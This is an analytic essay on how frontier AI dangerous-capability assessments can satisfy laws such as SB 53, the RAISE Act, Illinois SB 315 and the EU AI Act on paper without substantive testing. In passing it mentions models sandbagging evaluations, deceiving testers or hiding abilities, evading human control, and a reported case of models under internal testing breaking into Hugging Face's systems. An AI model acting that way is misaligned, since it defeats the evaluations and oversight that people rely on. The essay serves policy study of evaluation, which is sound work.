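# Minimal-Compliance Risk Assessment: The Gap Between Paperwork and Substantive Testing in AI Rules

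## What a dangerous-capability assessment is, and when it is only paperwork

A dangerous-capability assessment examines whether an artificial intelligence model could contribute to mass harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The model's developer usually conducts the assessment before release and publishes some account of it. The practice began as voluntary, but several places now legally require it of the largest developers. A developer can often meet that requirement with documents that reveal little about what the model can do. A minimal-compliance assessment does only what the letter of a rule requires. A substantive test is one that could have produced a result unfavorable to the developer and whose result bears on the actual risk.

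The models in question are frontier models, the most capable of the foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to build and can serve many different applications. Which models count as frontier changes as the field advances. The report's examples for March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and newer systems have since overtaken both. Legislators need a firmer definition, so they define a frontier developer, the company that trains such models, by the computing power it uses and often by its revenue as well.

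Developers have largely decided for themselves which capabilities count as dangerous. They do so in safety frameworks, published plans that state which capabilities a company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such plans. Three threats recur most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up the development of more capable models. Beyond these, the plans differ. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, and the coding company Magic added autonomous replication, meaning a model that can copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. Meta kept to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological risks. Cohere's plan dealt with problems such as malware,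 discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not comparable to the threats above. Two companies can therefore both report that they assessed a model under their frameworks even though they looked for quite different things.

### From a threat to a report

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes its members' practice and distinguishes an evaluation from an assessment. An evaluation is a single structured test, while an assessment is the whole inquiry, including the reasoning from test results to a conclusion about risk.

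A dangerous-capability assessment starts with threat modelling, in which the developer and outside specialists work out who might cause severe harm, by what route, and what currently stops them. "Misuse of biology" is too vague to test. A useful threat description is specific enough to design an experiment around, such as "a person with an undergraduate science degree who can find a published protocol but cannot carry it out at the bench".

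Next the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic set one such threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI set a comparable threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Neither wording specifies how much help is significant or meaningful, which leaves much of that judgment to whoever interprets the test results. METR found that two developers, xAI and Magic, relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily, but its precision doesn't make it safer if the benchmark is a poor measure of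 the danger.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches to testing, which differ greatly in the resources they require and the strength of the evidence they give. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, typically by running both through standard question sets in biology or programming. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts think is an obstacle for attackers, such as practical laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless stand-in for a substantial part of the attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. The Forum suggests that a relative assessment is usually enough for models well short of the frontier, and that developers should move to a more demanding approach when a less demanding one is inconclusive.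 Every approach also depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out the most a model can do. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment on elicitation.

Test results can be misread without anyone noticing. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but it may also mean that the model refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rule out these other explanations before treating a low score as a sign of low capability.

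The developer then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, test further, or stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. The Forum recommends that different people build and assess a model, and that developers establish in advance who is accountable for the decision.

Last, the developer writes a model report, often called a system card, which sets out the tests and their results. Outsiders seldom see the earlier stages directly, so regulators and journalists have to judge the assessment mostly from this document.

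### Four questions a checker can ask

Anyone who checks an assessment can ask whether the required document exists and whether the developer followed the prescribed procedure, such as testing before release and getting sign-off from the right people. They can also ask whether the developer kept to the thresholds, tests and responses promised in its own plan, which is called a conformance audit, and whether the risk is in fact low. An adequacy review partly answers the last question by examining whether the plan, if followed, would keep the risk acceptably low. The rest of the answer depends on what the tests found and how far the results can be trusted.

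Each check takes much more effort than the one before. Anyone with a web browser can check that a document exists, but checking conformance requires access to company records. Judging the risk requires people who understand biology or computer security, and perhaps access to the model.

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. The developer's framework commits it to evaluate, before every release, whether the model could significantly help a beginner make a known biological weapon, to consult outside biologists, to get approval from a safety committee, and to publish a report. Now imagine two versions of the report, each thirty pages long.

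In one version, the developer's report mostly describes the threat, the company's committees and the test set, and covers the results in one paragraph. The model, Heron, answered 61 percent of multiple-choice biology questions correctly, against 64 percent for the previous model, which has been on sale for a year. Two biologists spent an afternoon with Heron and found nothing that worried them. A committee concluded that Heron falls below the threshold and approved the release.

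The developer produced the document and did everything its framework promised, and Heron may well be harmless. But the developer tested the version it meant to sell, which refuses many questions about dangerous biology, and the scoring software counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that knows more than its predecessor but refuses more often could therefore get this score. The previous model had itself won approval through comparison with an older one, and nobody found out whether any of these models could help a beginner in a laboratory. A checker who reads the thirty accurate pages learns almost nothing about the risk.

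In the other version, the developer asked its biologists which step usually defeats beginners, and they named hands-on laboratory work. It recruited 200 beginners and gave them a harmless protocol with similar difficulties. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had a copy of Heron with the refusals removed. Before the trial, the developer wrote down that a gap of 20 percentage points in completion rates would count as crossing the threshold. Twenty-two people finished without Heron and 26 with it. With groups of that size, the true gap could plausibly be as large as about 16 points, which is still below the threshold. The committee approved the release here too.

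Heron is equally dangerous in both versions, and the committee reaches the same verdict. The second report does not prove that the risk is low. A critic could object that 20 points is too lax, that the biologists picked the wrong step, or that a trained attacker matters more than a beginner. But the trial could have gone against the developer, and the report is specific enough for critics to raise these objections. A conformance audit would pass both reports, because either an afternoon with two biologists or a trial with 200 people would fulfill the promise to "evaluate". An adequacy review of the framework could have caught that vague promise before Heron existed.

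### Decoupling, symbolic compliance and the audit society

Sociologists described this kind of gap decades before frontier models existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as offices, policies and programmes, because society regards them as proper rather than because they help coordinate the work. They argued that this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. When the expected structure does not suit the work, close inspection would expose the mismatch, so the organisation loosens the link between the two, evaluation becomes ceremonial, and performance data disappear from view. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In their examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and a sick worker must receive accepted medical procedures from a doctor, with less concern for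 whether the treatment works.

They did not expect this pattern everywhere. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high-school graduate. Organisations have to attend to results when outsiders can easily judge the product, and otherwise they fall back on following accepted procedure. A frontier model's contribution to catastrophic risk seems hard to judge in the same way as a school's results, because the harm is rare, perhaps unprecedented, and a model that has avoided causing harm only by luck looks the same from outside as a safe one. Their article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, though, and does not measure how common the pattern is.

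Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, split the idea into two forms. In one, an organisation has a policy but does not follow it, a gap between policy and practice. In the other, it follows the policy faithfully but the policy does not serve its purpose, a gap between means and ends. They consider the second form more prevalent and more consequential, partly because growing demands for accountability press organisations to do what their policies promise. The distinction closely matches the checker's questions. A conformance audit can expose a developer that skipped its promised tests, but not the problem with the first Heron report, where the developer kept every promise and the promises were poor.

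Bromley and Powell also list what happens when an organisation monitors activities whose link to their purpose is unclear: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources drift away from core goals. These effects are a problem for anyone who would fix a thin assessment by demanding a longer one. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provided for their own revision. Revision is sensible in a fast-moving field, but perpetual reform would look the same from outside, and it is impossible to tell which it is from the texts alone.

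The gap can also spread from the organisation into the law, as Edelman (2016) traced in *Working Law*. American employers almost universally adopted antidiscrimination policies after the Civil Rights Act, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior posts, and tend to earn less. Part of Edelman's explanation is that the law is broad and ambiguous, so managers work out what it means in practice, often through largely symbolic measures. Courts then take the presence of a policy, a personnel manual or a training programme as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it works. Over time the companies' idea of compliance becomes the legal one. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, reported the same process in data protection, where audits and paper trails stand in for actual privacy.

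*Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay that applies Edelman's argument to financial regulation, lists three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Frontier AI plainly lacks clear outcome measures. The developers' own thresholds use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which suggests there will be plenty of ambiguity too. If a court or regulator comes to accept the existence of a safety framework as evidence of care, the first Heron report will satisfy it as well as the second and cost far less.

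Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, gives reasons for caution about the obvious response of sending in an outside checker. He described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as the methods of financial audit spread to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Political demand for accountability drove the growth, which in his view outpaced what audits could deliver. Audits also changed the organisations under examination, since people reshape their work into something an auditor can check. An AI developer under such pressure might well prefer multiple-choice benchmarks to laboratory trials, because benchmarks leave a tidy record. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledges limits to the thesis and takes up critics' complaints that he centred on the United Kingdom, offered no theory of the mechanism behind the effects,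 and tended to choose cases because they showed the problem. The last complaint matters most here, because cases chosen that way show that audits can be hollow but not how often they are, so it would be a mistake to treat every outside check of an AI developer as ritual.

A gap between paperwork and testing doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence which ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", since the people involved often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examined the question more directly, using 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies. It found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a company had no firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes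 emerged as local units each responded on their own. A biology team and a release team at an AI developer could likewise produce a thin assessment without anyone deciding to.

Because the science of AI evaluation is immature, developers are even more likely to produce thin assessments in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues refer to a lack of rigorous science in the field, and the Frontier Model Forum calls its own account a snapshot of practices that are changing quickly. Standard question sets stop being informative once models score near the top, and old tests may not detect new abilities such as operating a computer. The Forum also accepts that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety. That is probably the right position for a young field, since tests fixed by rule today would soon measure the wrong things. It also means that the developer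 in the first Heron report can sincerely believe it followed accepted practice, and that a checker who disagrees has to argue about the quality of the evidence.

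## What current AI laws require, and the least that would satisfy them

Four laws matter most to a developer that has to assess a frontier model: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), and the European Union's AI Act. The three American statutes share most of their wording. They apply to anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

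The American statutes also share a definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Providing information that is available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The definition also seems to exclude attacks by a hacker who uses a model as a skilled assistant and supervises it closely, although METR found help with cyberattacks among the threats that developers' own frameworks name most often.

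### What each text demands

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text, shows that little of it concerns testing as such. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of third parties to assess risk, and the risks of using models internally. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments it conducted under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

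The Act does not directly require developers to run tests, but a developer that promises tests in its framework must carry them out. The Act sets no standard for what developers promise. It encourages them to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose, but does not require it. In its findings, the legislature noted that not all developers report consistently and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet the operative sections let each company choose its own thresholds, tests and format.

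Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, but employees who handle safety risks can sue if a developer breaks the whistleblower rules. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework, but not merely because an honest assessment reached the wrong conclusion.

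New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The final version is close to SB 53, with two differences that matter for minimal compliance. The amended text, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects. The Act also gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and to consider further reporting and publication requirements.

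Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It is the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, describes the audit in detail. Two law firms' summaries of the signed Act, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, agree with it on the main points. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.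 Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

Employees can be another kind of check, since they see stages of an assessment that never reach a model report. California's SB 53 provides for an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors. Illinois provides for the same, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California. New York has no equivalent.

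Only the EU directly requires developers to test their models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can show compliance by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

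The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the most demanding of these texts on how to test. Signatories must evaluate models with scientific rigour, which covers internal validity (the result reflects the model, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds in real conditions) and reproducibility. When eliciting a model's capabilities, they must minimise the risk of underestimating them, guard against a model that deceives its testers, and match the effort realistic attackers could make. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk.

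Under the chapter, a signatory may skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. It may also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code |
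|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do the duties start? | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audits: 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Must the developer test? | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Yes, including adversarial testing |
| To what standard? | The developer's own | The developer's own, described in detail; the state may add rules | The developer's own | State of the art; the Code adds rules on rigour and elicitation |
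| Who checks? | No routine checker; the Attorney General can sue | A state office receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | A yearly private auditor checks compliance; the Attorney General can sue | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exemptions |
| What does the public see? | Framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions | Framework and summaries of assessments, with redactions | The same, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk; the full report goes to the AI Office |
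| What if the assessment is wrong? | Nothing for an honest error; up to $1 million for a misleading statement or broken promise | Nothing for an honest error; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Nothing for an honest error; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | The Commission can order changes or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

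### The cheapest lawful filing

Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron wants to spend as little as it lawfully can in California. Its framework could give each of the ten subjects a paragraph. The paragraph on thresholds could say that a model crosses the line when the safety committee judges that it gives expert-level help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available. The developer could promise to compare each new model with its predecessor on question sets of its own choice. It could write that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful, and then consult none. The model report would list the release date, supported languages and other routine facts that the Act names, with a sentence or two each on what the company assessed, what it found, who else took part and what other steps it took.

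The developer would still have to do the little that it promised and describe it truthfully. The Attorney General could also argue that a framework this empty is not a "compliant document", and a closing provision that courts should construe the Act liberally to serve its purposes would support that argument somewhat. But the Act requires a description of the developer's approach, and even a short description of a weak approach is one, so it's hard to predict how a court would respond.

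Most of this slack comes from the statute itself. Guidance could not turn a duty to describe thresholds into a duty to run a trial with 200 beginners, and only the legislature could remove the exclusion for publicly available information. Other gaps exist because the statute doesn't say how much a "summary" must contain, when a modified model counts as "substantially" modified, or what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company. An agency could settle these points, but California gave no agency a clear mandate to settle them. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the Act, has express power to make regulations only about accepting federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but it can only recommend changes.

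California and New York also differ on reports about internal use. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any" assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office in writing. In New York, the state's office has to agree to a different schedule.

In New York the same developer would have to write more, but it could fill forty pages with its question sets, scoring software and committee membership without finding out whether Heron helps a beginner in a laboratory. The lack of a duty to test is again a gap in the law's text, but the unclear meaning of "in detail" is a gap in guidance that the state can fill. The state could require every framework to say which version of the model the developer tests, how it scores refusals and how many attempts it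 allows. Such a rule would expose the flaw in the thin Heron report, and it looks like a natural use of the power to implement the Act. A rule that prescribed a particular laboratory trial would be more open to challenge, because the section on rulemaking mentions extra reporting and publication but not testing.

Illinois would add the cost of an auditor, and the developer would have good reason to keep its framework short. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework section, including whether the company followed its own plan, but the statute does not require a review of whether that plan is adequate. Like any conformance audit, this one would pass the thin Heron report. A developer that had promised 200 participants and recruited 180 would face a finding. The audit guards well against broken promises, but it also gives firms a mild reason to promise less.

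The audit has other limits. The engrossed bill grants the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, but does not mention access to staff or to the model. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking. State officials receive the audit report with redactions. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the science of frontier safety has few settled standards. This leaves auditors without clear guidance on method, so much will depend on what the first ones treat as normal.

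A developer that has signed the EU's Code has the least scope for minimal compliance. Its easiest route is the exemption for a model that is similarly safe or safer, which rests largely on showing that the new model scores no higher than a reference model on suitable benchmarks and raises no materially different danger. This resembles the thin Heron report, which based its conclusion on a score of 61 percent against the predecessor's 64. But a developer that counted refusals as wrong answers would struggle to reconcile that with the Code's rules on elicitation. A model that outscores all its predecessors, as most flagship releases do, cannot use this route at all. Its developer must appoint outside evaluators or be able to show the AI Office that it searched for them without success.

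The remaining uncertainty in Europe is mostly about guidance. "State of the art" changes every few months, and until European standards bodies write a harmonised standard, developers and the Commission have to argue case by case about what it means. One gap does come from the law's text, because Article 55 does not require developers to publish test results. Under the Code, the public may see only a summary, so outsiders could know less about a rigorous European assessment than about a superficial Californian one.

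### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of a law that holds a company to its own commitments came within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

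The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then claimed that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards meant to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

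OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the new model's system card had clarified its intent, which was to require the extra safeguards only where high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Proxy tests for autonomy and the judgement of internal experts had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

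Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

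On cybersecurity, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model was dangerous but applied the safeguards anyway, while on autonomy it lacked a definitive measure and concluded that the safeguards did not apply. Either choice may be defensible, but the framework that binds OpenAI did not clearly settle whether safeguards should apply when the evidence is uncertain, so the company decided for itself as it released the model.

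SB 53 has no rule for deciding whether OpenAI's clarification in the system card explained its framework or changed it. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, this duty did not arise. If it narrowed the promise, it was a modification, and there is a strong argument that the unmodified text governed the release. The Act also does not assign any official to interpret a framework before a model goes on sale.

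The exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith protects a company accused of misleading the public, but the separate clause that penalises a developer for failing to follow its framework has no such exception. If a judge found that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it did not might reduce the penalty but would not obviously excuse the company. The instruction to construe the Act liberally would also favour the stricter reading. But companies write frameworks as statements of policy whose terms change with the technology, so a judge may hesitate to read one like a statute.

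A wider problem is that a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that its next plan should promise less or use vaguer language. OpenAI faced this claim because it had written down a specific safeguard for a specific level of risk. A rival that had never made the promise could have released an identical model without any possible breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a related point when he called the alleged violation embarrassing because the Act requires so little: adopt a plan of your choice, change it as needed, and don't violate it or lie about it.

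Publishing the framework still had some effect. A small group with no access to the model, the company's records or any official power compared two public documents and found a possible breach within days. OpenAI then had to explain in public that its finding on autonomy rested on proxies and internal judgement. Neither would have been likely if the framework had stayed private. But the group could not test whether the model needed the safeguards, and the Act gives that job to nobody else. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale use of its models inside the company.

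### The case for disclosure first

The best defence of laws this light is that they are meant to produce knowledge, and that stricter rules should wait for it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma. It relies on companies, which hold much of the relevant expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Later laws can then build on what the disclosures reveal.

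The argument fits the state of the science, since fixed tests go out of date quickly. It also fits the politics, since other states could copy a modest law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Governor Gavin Newsom's signing statement called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois followed within a year.

Whether the strategy works depends on the evidence in the reports. A hundred reports as thin as the Heron one would provide little. Each developer picks its own thresholds and tests, so even good reports may be hard to compare. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries will make reports easier to collect, but not necessarily easier to compare. Verification is also the weaker half of the design in California's version, because the Act gives the state reports and a right to sue but no power to inspect a model or commission a test.

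Singer and colleagues accept part of this. They call the Act a first step, treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide, and write that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Several contributors have an interest in that decision, which the report discloses. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

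The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly, although incident reports should be the strongest evidence they produce. Under all three state laws, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this materially raises catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the episode fell outside California's disclosure rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. A legislature that is waiting for evidence before it acts needs a definition broad enough to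 cover such incidents.

### The federal proposal

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would replace much of this with a single national scheme. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose more duties on larger companies. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Illinois has similar requirements, but under the Act a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, so a company could no longer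 decide alone how little to promise. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also face an adequacy review. They would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. At least every six months, it would report on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, identify any weaknesses and recommend corrections. To get a licence, the organization would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods for approval. It could lose the licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

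The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that forecasts enormous benefits could therefore justify a considerable risk, and forecasts of benefit are even harder to check than forecasts of harm. The bill is stricter in other areas, adding help with cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk and counting loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. It is weaker on misleading model reports, which are violations only if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate.

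Breaches of these duties could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that violating a suspension order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. It also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state laws the bill is meant to pre-empt, so the states would give up their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in exchange. Until Congress acts, the closest thing to a national commitment is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor but, as the Associated Press reported, leaves the companies to police themselves.

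## How to judge whether a capability test supports its conclusion

Under any of these laws, someone has to read a model report and decide whether the tests in it support the developer's conclusion. A careful reader can learn a good deal even without access to the model, because a sound test produces details to report that a superficial one does not.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for this job in its standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, comparison with humans, and interpretation. A grader awards each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for details published elsewhere. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer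 can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. *STREAM* is in its first version, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the drafts.

The standard grades only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer could meet it with a badly flawed test, provided that readers get enough information to see the flaws. It is designed for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so it would only partly fit the trial with 200 beginners in the second Heron report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three real reports. A checker can use the standard's questions to find out what the developer did, but still has to judge whether that was good enough.

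### The threat and the threshold

The threat description is the place to start. It should name the attacker, the route, and the ability of the model that would help. In the example text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, the threat is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most dangerous known pathogens. Most such groups are stopped by a lack of laboratory technique, so the fictional developer tests whether its model can troubleshoot experiments. The developer also admits that the questions do not specifically cover pathogens that people have used as weapons. A thin report names only a subject, such as "biological risk", and then lists benchmarks.

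The choice of attacker sets the standard for the rest of the assessment. A group with $15,000 can try many times, pay for tools and look for ways around the model's refusals. If the developer gave its model one attempt at each question and left all its refusals in place, it tested what a much weaker attacker than the one it described could do.

The report should print at least one test question, with any dangerous parts blacked out, and state whether it is typical. One question is often enough to show whether the test measures textbook knowledge or practical judgement.

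The next thing to check is the reasoning that connects a score to the threshold, which depends on whether the test is easier or harder than the real task. If the test is easier, a model that fails it almost certainly can't do the real task, but a model that passes may still be harmless. If it is harder, a pass is alarming and a failure proves little. *STREAM* gives a good example, in which an imaginary developer uses a multiple-choice test that is easier than laboratory work. Science undergraduates average 60 percent on the test. The developer treats a score below 60 as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a score above 60 as weak evidence that it has the ability and a reason for further testing.

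*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a case where OpenAI gave little support for the same step. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests and scored near the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold, or what result would have crossed it. The company may have had good reasons, but outsiders couldn't check them.

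A test can also become too easy to rule anything out. This happened to a set of short hacking tasks used by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed almost all of the longest tasks, so the institute could no longer put a reliable upper limit on the models' abilities. A developer in this position needs a harder test before it can claim that its model is below a threshold.

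The developer should also have fixed the threshold before it saw the results. Someone who knows that the model scored 66 percent can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 70. The best evidence is a dated record with an outside body, and *STREAM* asks developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after the test. If the report leaves this out, a reader can compare it with the developer's previous report, as Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that it no longer considered one of its biology tests valid for ruling out danger, because models scored too high on it. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that they were below the threshold on that test and did not mention its earlier judgement.

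### Elicitation: how hard the testers tried

Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless even when everyone involved is honest. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Several 2026 experiments measured how much the configuration matters by varying it with the same model.

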